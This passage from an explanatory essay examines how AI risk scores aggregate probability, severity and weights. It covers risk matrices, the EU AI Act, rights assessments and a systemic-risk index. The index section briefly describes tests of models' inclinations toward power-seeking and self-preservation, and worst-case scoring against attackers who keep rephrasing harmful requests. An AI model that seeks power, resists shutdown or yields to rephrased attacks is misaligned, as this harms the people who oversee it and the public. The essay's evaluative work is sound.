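A risk matrix is a table with probability levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or number sets the risk's priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. If more severe risks tend to be less likely, its rankings can be worse than random.

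A matrix with two levels on each side can be worse than chance at identifying the larger of two risks. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each at 0.5. It rates a risk low if both numbers are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above. Consider a set of risks whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and gets a low rating. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has an expected harm of only 0.035 but gets a medium rating. Every medium risk in this set has less expected harm than every low one. An official who uses the matrix to pick the larger of a low risk and a medium risk from this set will therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

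According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, the basic result about ranking errors assumes that probability and impact are independent and evenly spread. A negative correlation between them makes errors more likely. Probability and impact are probably negatively correlated for AI risks, since chatbots often give slightly bad advice but very rarely help anyone start an epidemic.

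Cox's criticism is about quantitative risk, which the example measures by expected harm. The matrix gives a medium rating both to a risk with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 and to the frequent, trivial risk. Somebody who especially fears disasters might welcome the first rating, but would want the frequent, trivial risk rated lowest.

The numbers in the cells can also contain weights. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix with five levels of likelihood and four of consequence, and found no explanation for its weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wall describes the cell scores as products, but the printed scores are sums:

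score = 0.4 × likelihood level + 0.6 × consequence level

A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, and a negligible harm that is almost certain scores 2.6. Multiplying the levels would reverse that order, giving the catastrophe 4 and the negligible harm 5 before weighting. The weights would then have no effect on the ranking, because they would multiply every cell by 0.24.

Matrices are still popular. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of papers from the petroleum industry, found 30 that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but values them for presenting complex data concisely and for getting timely results from a workshop. Other defenders say there is no alternative because numerical information is "scarce or nonexistent", a phrase Wall quotes. Wall replies that experts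 would be more useful helping to build a quantitative model than picking cells in a matrix. Choosing a level requires a probability judgement anyway, and people make those judgements badly. According to Wall, they tend to treat any chance below about 5% as zero, which would leave out many of the AI catastrophes that worry experts most.

Talbot's points are good reasons to use a chart in a workshop, but a chart can show numerical ranges as easily as levels. Assessors could draw each risk as a box on two axes that rise by factors of ten, with its expected harm printed beside it.

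### The word "combination" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk in Article 3(2) as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without saying how to combine them. The method can affect how a system is regulated, because the Act bans systems whose risk is unacceptable, imposes requirements on high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. It lists sensitive uses that normally count as high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets companies exclude a system from that category if they judge that it poses no significant risk.

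In August 2026, Gustavo Gil Gasiola, Sarah Cen and Frederike Zufall proposed an interpretation in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They note that neither the European Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. Calculating it as expected harm has what they call a blind spot, because an extreme harm with a tiny probability can come out as minimal risk. In their view, this doesn't fit a law that bans some practices outright. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on how likely harm is in a particular case. The list of high-risk uses likewise starts from severe effects, and a low probability matters only afterwards, under Article 6(3).

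Gasiola, Cen and Zufall conclude that the Act implies a severity-first approach within a wider balancing exercise. The regulator would consider the expected harm without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the harm, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities. It would then choose the lowest risk category that keeps the balanced risk at an acceptable level. This would explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, where the interference with workers' rights may be just as serious but the purpose is better.

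Gasiola, Cen and Zufall's interpretation accounts for the exceptions well. The evidence for putting severity first is weaker, because the bans are also compatible with judging systems by expected harm. A camera that identifies everyone in a public square interferes with their privacy every time it runs, so the probability of that harm is close to 100%. Another ban, on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so the ban itself depends partly on probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall treat this as a second check after severity, but the text is also compatible with considering both together.

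The order of the checks affects the result only under some designs. If a regulator used one fixed threshold for severity and another for probability, the same systems would pass whichever it checked first. In the hospital example, the order matters because the managers apply a single threshold and then rank the remaining flaws by expected harm.

Balancing also combines probability, severity, benefits and regulatory costs into one category. Readers can't tell from a high-risk label whether the danger is large or the safeguards are just cheap. A regulator could make this clear by publishing its assessment of each of the four items along with the category.

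### Risk hacking

Companies often classify their own systems, so they have an incentive to choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall call this "risk hacking". In one of their examples, a company estimates probability from the harms it has observed and therefore collects as little data as possible. Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one conversation in 1,000. A company that checks 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no harm and reporting a probability of zero. If it checked 10,000, it would almost certainly find some harm.

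Companies can also choose the aggregation rule that favours their own system. If three different companies had made the hospital's three systems, each could claim, without falsifying any numbers, that its system had the lowest risk. The maker of the dosing system would use expected harm, the maker of the scheduling system would use the worst case, and the maker of the triage system would use the weighted sum.

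A regulator could prevent most of this by fixing the event, the period, the minimum amount of testing and the aggregation rule before companies see their results. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall advise requiring several estimates of probability, and the same approach would work for aggregation rules. A company whose system ranks low under expected harm but high under a severity-first rule would then have to show both results.

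### Whether to add rights together

The harms covered by the AI Act include damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, would score each right separately, so that a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. Suppose a credit-scoring system rates 1 out of 4 for harm to privacy and 4 out of 4 for discrimination. Its average is 2.5, the same as for a system that rates 2 and 3. If the privacy rating were 3 instead, the lender could bring down the average by lowering it, but this would not help applicants refused a loan because of their ethnicity. Mantelero would leave any balancing against other interests until after each right has been scored.

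Mantelero also criticises a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to add a severity score of up to 6 to a likelihood score of up to 4. A harm with the maximum severity of 6 and a likelihood of 1 would then score 7, the same as a harm with a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4.

The institute wrote its proposal for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The organisation later adopted a less prescriptive method, published in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Assessors consider the seriousness, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible effect on each affected group. HUDERIA allows them to combine these using formulas, matrices or qualitative rules, and leaves the choice to the authorities or the project team. It suggests that any method take account of both grave harms to a few people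 and mild harms to many, which an average could easily hide.

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, object to reducing rights to harms that are easy to count, which are mostly financial and medical. They place interferences with a right on a spectrum. For example, staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there is worse, and filming them in their living room through a window is worse still, though none of these need cost the person any money.

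Malgieri and Santos also show how a sum can count the same wrong several times. If a company doesn't tell people they can withdraw their consent to the use of their data, it breaches at least four provisions of the EU's data-protection law, but all four protect the same interest. Malgieri and Santos describe their own measures of severity as "cumulative and additive", but warn that judging severity is not a straightforward calculation.

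Gasiola, Cen and Zufall cite Malgieri and Santos, as well as the Council of Europe, in support of putting severity first, but these sources offer limited support. Malgieri and Santos say that severity comes before likelihood because an assessor has to identify an interference before estimating its probability, and because researchers already understand likelihood better. Those are reasons to study severity first, but they don't imply that a rare, grave interference should outrank a common, milder one. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe tells assessors to consider both probability and severity when deciding which harms to deal with first.

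The main reply to the case against adding up rights is that refusing to compare them still sets priorities, an objection that non-aggregators also face. Munaretto points out in *Fundamental Rights and Limited Possibilities* that when a right requires the state to provide something, giving more to one person always leaves less for others. If an agency can afford to fix either a biased system that affects 200 applicants or a data leak that affects 50,000 people, and it fixes the bias, it has treated unfairness to one applicant as at least as important as the privacy of 250 people.

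When scores are kept separate, people can also end up applying an aggregation rule that nobody chose. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes a tool that gives every right in the EU's Charter its own score from severity and probability. Suppose one system scores 4 on one right and 1 on five others, while another scores 3 on all six. An official who deals with the highest individual score first is applying a worst-case rule and will start with the first system, although the second system's total is twice as high (18 against 9).

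Other legal scholars see comparison as part of justice. Sartor (2010) argues that a just choice should maximise the combined benefit to all the interests at stake, taking account of their relative importance. The proportionality test that Novelli and colleagues use also depends on people being able to weigh one right against another. But comparing rights doesn't necessarily produce numbers that can be added. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall suggest inferring an order of importance from court decisions. If courts repeatedly put data protection ahead of a company's freedom to do business, that shows which matters more in such cases but not by how much. Damages don't measure this difference either. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose data it had transferred unlawfully, but this doesn't show how many such transfers would be as bad as one unfair trial.

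This reply doesn't defeat Mantelero's order of work, which only postpones the comparison. Assessors can score each right separately, and whoever has to choose between systems can then state the rule for comparing the scores. A few rights may deserve a fixed limit instead of a weight, as basic liberties do for Rawls. The European Court of Human Rights has called the right to life and the ban on torture the "most fundamental provisions" of its convention, and the ban on torture has no exceptions.

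### Aversion to catastrophe

Expected harm treats ten certain deaths as equal to a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths. Many people would consider the second worse. Wall argues that a common definition of risk, which asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, needs a fourth question: "How do you feel about it?" One way to include an answer is to raise the number of deaths to a power k before multiplying by the probability:

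score = probability × deaths^k

If k is 1, the score is expected harm, so ten certain deaths and a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths both score 10. If k is 1.2, the first scores about 16 and the second about 40. The hospital's geometric mean with 80% of the weight on deaths was an extreme case of k above 1, since it ranks risks in the same order as a k of 4.

Some arguments for a higher k are factual. A disaster that kills 1,000 people at once may overwhelm hospitals, bankrupt insurers and cause panic. An analyst can include those effects in the consequence estimate, but then raising k because of them counts them twice. Another argument is that averages are a good guide when there are many small, independent risks, because good and bad years roughly cancel out, but a society that suffers a large enough catastrophe may not recover in time to benefit from the good years. This argument is strong for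 extinction or the collapse of a state but weak for 1,000 deaths in a large country.

The remaining judgement is that each death is worse when many people die together. The obvious objection is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in a disaster. Acting on this judgement also leads to more deaths on average. With a k of 1.2, an official would accept 21 certain deaths to avoid the 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, although the expected number of deaths from that risk is only ten.

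Psychological research doesn't settle what k should be. Wall recommends a formula based on studies of how people make risky choices, in which losses count more than gains but each additional loss counts less than the one before. The power applied to losses is typically between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.7, ten certain deaths would score 5 and the 1% chance of 1,000 deaths would score 1.3, which is the opposite of aversion to catastrophe. These studies describe how people choose, and a government could reasonably decide to choose differently.

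Aversion to catastrophe also makes it harder to rank safeguards one at a time. Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of measures when their uncertain effects are correlated. Suppose an attack on the hospital would kill 100 patients, and has a 60% chance of coming by email and a 40% chance of coming through a supplier. Two email safeguards would each save 50 patients if the attack came by email, and one supplier safeguard would save 50 if it came through a supplier. The hospital can afford two of the three. Each email safeguard is expected to save 30 patients and the supplier safeguard 20, so both email safeguards rank first on a priority list. Buying them leaves a 40% chance of 100 deaths. Buying one of each kind guarantees 50 deaths, which is worse on average but better for anyone whose k is above about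 1.32.

An analyst who uses a k other than 1 must also state whether the power applies to the deaths in each event or to the year's total. With a k of 1.2, ten accidents that each kill 100 people score about 2,500 if scored one by one, and about 4,000 if the year's 1,000 deaths are scored together. Scoring events one by one could therefore let a company lower its score by describing one disaster as several smaller events.

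A simpler approach is to keep expected harm as the measure and add a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophe. For example, the hospital could choose the plan with the fewest expected deaths among those that keep the chance of 100 or more deaths below 1%. Such a limit is easy to state and check, though it treats 99 deaths very differently from 100.

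## Testing and publishing a score under different weights

Whoever publishes an AI risk score has to choose weights and an aggregation rule, and many readers would have chosen differently. The score can still be useful to them if the publisher releases it in parts:

1. Publish the estimates in natural units, with a range for each, in a file that anyone can download.
2. Publish the bottom and top of each scale, and the formula that turns the estimates into a score.
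3. Publish the weights in a separate table, with the exchange rates they imply, the reason for each and the names of the people who chose them.
4. Recalculate the score under other weights, and say which conclusions always hold and which depend on the choice.

Developers of indices often present their weighting procedures very openly but seldom justify the value judgements the weights imply, according to a report by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, quoted in *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013).

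### Three systems, three harms

Suppose a regulator compares three AI systems using the ranges from the swing-weighting example, which go up to 10,000 deaths, $50 billion in losses and 500,000 people wrongly refused a benefit. The refusals represent harm to rights.

| System | Expected deaths | Expected losses | Expected wrongful refusals | Scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8,000 | $10 billion | 150,000 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 |
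| Y | 3,000 | $35 billion | 200,000 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Z | 2,000 | $30 billion | 150,000 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 |

The score is a weighted sum of the scaled harms, with weights that add up to 1, and a higher score is worse. Here are the results under four weight profiles:

| Profile (deaths, losses, rights) | Value of a death | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $5 million | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
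| Deaths first (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | $15 million | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Losses first (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | $1.7 million | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Rights first (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | $5 million | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Y is the most harmful system in three of the four profiles, but that count means little, because the regulator could have listed three profiles that give deaths more weight. The second column is more informative. It shows that only one profile is close to the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million, and that profile ranks X as the most harmful.

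Y scores worse than Z in every row, and would under any positive weights, because it does more harm on all three dimensions. This result depends on the estimates. If Y might cause from 1,500 to 5,000 deaths and Z from 1,000 to 4,000, the regulator should repeat the comparison on simulated values and report how often Y is still worse on all three dimensions. The result would also stop holding for all positive weights if the regulator added a fourth harm, such as leaks of personal data, and Z turned out worse on that.

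X and Y need a break-even test. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

X − Y = 0.5 × (deaths weight) − 0.5 × (economic weight) − 0.1 × (rights weight)

X is therefore worse only if the deaths weight exceeds the economic weight plus 0.2 times the rights weight. If the other two weights stay equal to each other, the deaths weight has to rise only from 33.3% (equal weights) to just over 37.5% for X to move into first place.

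The same test is easier to debate in natural units. X causes 5,000 more deaths than Y, but $25 billion less in losses and 50,000 fewer wrongful refusals. Someone who values a refusal at $25,000, as the panel in the swing-weighting example did, should rank X as worse if they value avoiding a death at more than $5.25 million. Ben, at $13 million, would rank X as worse, and Ana, at $1 million, would rank Y as worse.

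### Sampling every possible weighting

An analyst can also test thousands of weightings with stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) credits the method to Lahdelma and colleagues, who published it in 1998 for decisions in which people don't know the weights or can't agree on them. A computer draws a random set of weights, ranks the options and repeats this many times. An option's rank acceptability index for a given place is the share of draws in which it takes that place. With 10,000 draws, the shares are accurate to about one percentage point.

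With only three harms, geometry gives the exact answer. The possible weightings form a triangle, and each corner puts the whole weight on one harm. The line on which X and Y tie cuts off the deaths corner, and X is the most harmful system in the part cut off. Measured from that corner, the line meets one side halfway along and the other five-sixths of the way along, so the part cut off is 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12 of the triangle.

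| System | Most harmful | Second | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Y | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Z | 0% | 40% | 60% |

X is almost as likely to come last as first, and it takes the middle place in only 18% of weightings. Averaging the places, a common way to turn such a table into a single ranking, would put X in the middle with an average of 1.98 and hide that people with different values disagree most about X.

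The method can also work backwards from a ranking to the weights that would produce it. The average of all the weightings that put X first is 56% on deaths, 17% on losses and 28% on rights. For Y it is 17%, 45% and 37%. A reader who doesn't want to set weights can see which average is closer to their own view.

The confidence factor accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. It is the probability that an option ranks first under its own average weights. Under its average weights, X would rank first unless it caused fewer than 5,000 deaths. If there is a 10% chance of that, and the other estimates are exact, X's confidence factor is 90%.

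*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies this analysis to rankings of countries by their progress in AI. It also describes a pairwise index, the share of weightings in which one option outranks another. In the example, Y is worse than Z in 100% of weightings, X is worse than Z in 60%, and X is worse than Y in 42%.

The 42% is not the probability that X is the most harmful system, because it depends on the probability distribution chosen for the weights (*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, 2023). When nothing is known about the weights, the usual choice is to treat every weighting as equally likely. That choice is also a judgement, because it gives someone who cares only about money as much say as someone who cares only about deaths.

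The result also depends on the scales. If the regulator raises the top of the loss scale from $50 billion to $100 billion, every loss score halves, and X comes first in 56% of weightings instead of 42%, although none of the systems has changed. Under the original scales, a panel might agree only that going from 10,000 deaths to none matters at least as much as eliminating the worst case of either other harm. X would then come first in 96% of the weightings consistent with that judgement. Even a weak agreement about values can therefore be more informative than a large simulation. A publisher who reports such a percentage should state which weightings it covers.

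### Weight and influence

The weights in a sum determine how much of one harm offsets another. Readers often mistake them for measures of how much each harm affects the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues measure that effect as the average percentage by which the variance of the scores would fall if one input were held fixed.

Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are uncorrelated and the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The 2011 preprint gives 1.6% for each of the last two, which must be a slip, because the three shares should add up to 100%.) Equal variances don't guarantee equal influence either. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each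 has about three times the influence of publications.

In real indices, too, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the score. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranked countries on health, education and income, the weights on the four inputs ranged from 11% to 33%. Their influence was almost equal, at 78% to 84%, because the inputs rise and fall together. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its components the same weight, but holding one fixed would have cut the index's variance by about two thirds, and holding the other fixed by less than a tenth. For most of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues tried to correct, no set of positive weights would have produced the influence that the developers intended.

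Paruolo and colleagues suggest telling users how much each input influences the score, which is good advice for AI scores too. They also suggest choosing weights that bring each input's influence closer to its target. This would be a mistake for severity weights because, as with entropy weighting, the value of a life would then depend on which systems were being compared.

The measure can also miss a harm's effect on the ranking. With equal weights in the example above, the squared correlation with the score is 57% for rights, 12% for deaths and zero for losses, yet leaving out losses would move X from second place to first. Three systems are too few for a stable statistic, but the same can happen with more. A publisher could list each harm's weight and influence next to the ranking without that harm.

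### How the Dutch government tested its weights

The Dutch national risk assessment compares threats as different as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. It has used several weight profiles, but only to test its main result. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues, 2012) describes the method used at the time. Experts rated each scenario from A to E on ten criteria, including deaths, costs and damage to democracy, and the standard result weighted all ten equally. Analysts then recalculated the totals with four other profiles.

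They also ran a version with equal weights on the country's five vital interests instead of on the ten criteria. Economic security had one criterion and physical security had three, so this change raised the weight on costs from 10% to 20% and lowered the weight on deaths from 10% to 6.7%.

In a third test, the analysts changed the value of the letters. Normally each letter counted three times as much as the one below, but they also tried equal steps and tenfold steps. Suppose one scenario gets an E on a single criterion and nothing on the rest, and another gets a C on all ten. With threefold steps, the first scores 81 and the second 90. With tenfold steps, the first scores 10,000 and the second 1,000. The order reverses when each letter counts for more than about 3.16 times the one below, so the standard threefold steps were close to the break-even point for this pair.

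The four profiles were originally meant to reflect the range of values in Dutch society. Willis, Potoglou and colleagues (2012) examined whether they did in *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, and the method guide reports that research for the government could not confirm that they did. The analysts kept the profiles anyway, to find scenarios whose importance depends on values. This seems reasonable, because a profile can show that a ranking is sensitive to values even if few people share the profile's values, though it can't show how many people would prefer the ranking it produces. In a separate evaluation, *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment*, Vlek (2013) listed a lack of stakeholder involvement among the method's weaknesses.

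The profiles seem to have disappeared since then. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023), by the government's network of security analysts (ANV), uses 18 criteria, and its description of the method doesn't mention weight profiles. But its supporting reports list each scenario's rating on every criterion, so readers can apply their own weights.

The boundaries between the levels are also unusually consistent in how they value a death. They pair 10 deaths with €50 million, 100 with €500 million, 1,000 with €5 billion and 10,000 with €50 billion, which implies €5 million per death at every boundary. In the scale from MIT and the University of Queensland, the implied value varied about a hundredfold.

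### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, which EuroSafeAI released in September 2026, has controls that do the calculations readers of the Dutch assessment have to do themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how the index scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. It uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped into four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

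Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the index scores models only on altered versions of each item. Four versions change the wording, formality or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. A fifth places the request in a realistic work setting, with documents and pressure to finish a task. A human reviewer compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% did for manipulation.

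Readers can switch between the average score and the worst-case score, which counts each item at the lowest score among its altered versions. All 18 models score lower in the worst case, by 14.76 to 36.59 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B look about equally safe on average (72.42 and 72.35), but in the worst case they score 35.83 and 50.28. The worst-case score is the better guide for someone worried about an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request, while the average may be better for ordinary use.

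Part of each fall from the average to the worst-case score comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. Suppose a model handles any version of any item safely 90% of the time, and its failures are random. Its average score is 90, but its worst-case score is 59, because it handles all five versions of an item safely only 59% of the time. The worst-case score is 31 points lower even though the model has no particular weak spot. Adding more versions could only lower the worst-case score, so the figures are comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions.

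A slider sets how much a model's general capability counts:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a general measure of ability), and w is the weight the reader chooses. Only safety counts at w = 0, while at w = 1 the safety tests have no effect and the least capable model gets the best score.

Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, and another has 60 and 20. The first scores higher at w = 0, by 90 to 60, but the second scores higher at w = 0.5, by 69 to 60. They tie at a w of about 0.37, and showing readers this tie point lets them judge whether the ranking is sensitive to the slider. The value 0.37 is harder to interpret, because w combines factual claims about risk with a preference about how cautious to be, as does the balance between capability and safety in Concordia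 AI's index. The capability index also measures general ability, so a model that improves at mathematics could be rated as more dangerous for manipulation.

There is no slider for the other weights. Each of the four risks counts for a quarter of the total. The score for loss of control comes from one set of multiple-choice questions about inclinations such as power-seeking and self-preservation. The score for manipulation averages eleven tests, including one that checks whether a model notices that a famous quotation is attributed to the wrong person. The loss-of-control questions therefore count eleven times as much as any single manipulation test.

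The dominance and break-even tests can be applied to the published figures. In the worst-case scores for developers, Anthropic is the safest on all four risks and Mistral the least safe, so no change in the weights could change their places. But xAI and Z.ai are nearly tied, at 59.6 and 59.3. xAI does better on weapons and cyberattacks, and Z.ai does better on loss of control and manipulation. Z.ai would move ahead if the combined weight on loss of control and manipulation rose from 50% to slightly more than 52.5%, with the weight split equally within each pair of risks. The dashboard would be more useful if it marked which places are secure and which are near ties.

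### Confusing readers and flattering products

Adjustable weights might confuse people. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and then rate their understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Sixteen said they understood how changing the capability weight affects the ranking, and 15 said the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings.

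These results don't show that the sliders caused the confusion. No comparison group saw a fixed score, and people who see a single grade may misjudge its limits just as often. The sample was small, and the survey asked people what they thought they understood without testing them. A better study would randomly assign readers to a fixed score or the sliders, then ask questions with right answers, such as whether a grade of B+ means a model is safe to release.

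Until someone runs that study, a publisher can reduce the risk of confusion by opening with a default score and a short list of conclusions that hold under every weight profile. Three or four named profiles are probably easier to use than a row of sliders.

The other worry is a version of risk hacking, in which people pick the weights that make their product look best. The maker of X could truthfully advertise it as the least harmful of the three systems, which is true under 40% of weightings. However, a fixed score still leaves the choice of weights to its designer, who may make it privately after seeing the results.

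Published estimates also make flattering claims easier to challenge. X causes 6,000 more deaths than Z but $20 billion less in losses, with the same number of refusals. Its maker can call it less harmful than Z only by valuing a death at less than $3.33 million, and a journalist could ask the company to defend that figure. Y is worse than Z under any positive weights, so its maker can't make the same claim.

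The publisher can also fix the default weights in advance, as with the aggregation rule, and ask anyone who quotes a score based on other weights to state them. A regulator that uses a score to decide which systems need strict rules should allow only one set of weights for that decision, but outsiders could still use the estimates to show what the decision would have been under different weights.

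### A checklist for published scores

1. Find out whether the score measures harm, test results or company conduct.
2. Look for estimates in natural units, with the event, the period and the population defined. If there are none, nobody can re-weight the harms.
3. Work out the exchange rate between two of the harms and say it aloud, as in "one death counts the same as $100,000".
4. List the harms that the score leaves out.
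5. Change the top of one scale and see whether the ranking changes.
6. Check which options are worse than others on every dimension.
7. For options with close scores, find the break-even weight and ask whether a reasonable person could be on the other side of it.
8. Try another aggregation rule, such as the worst case instead of the average.
9. Check whether the margin of error covers the weights as well as the estimates.
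10. Ask who chose the weights, whether they had already seen the results, and whether they gain from the ranking.
11. If a score has risen since the last edition, ask for the old systems' scores under the new method.
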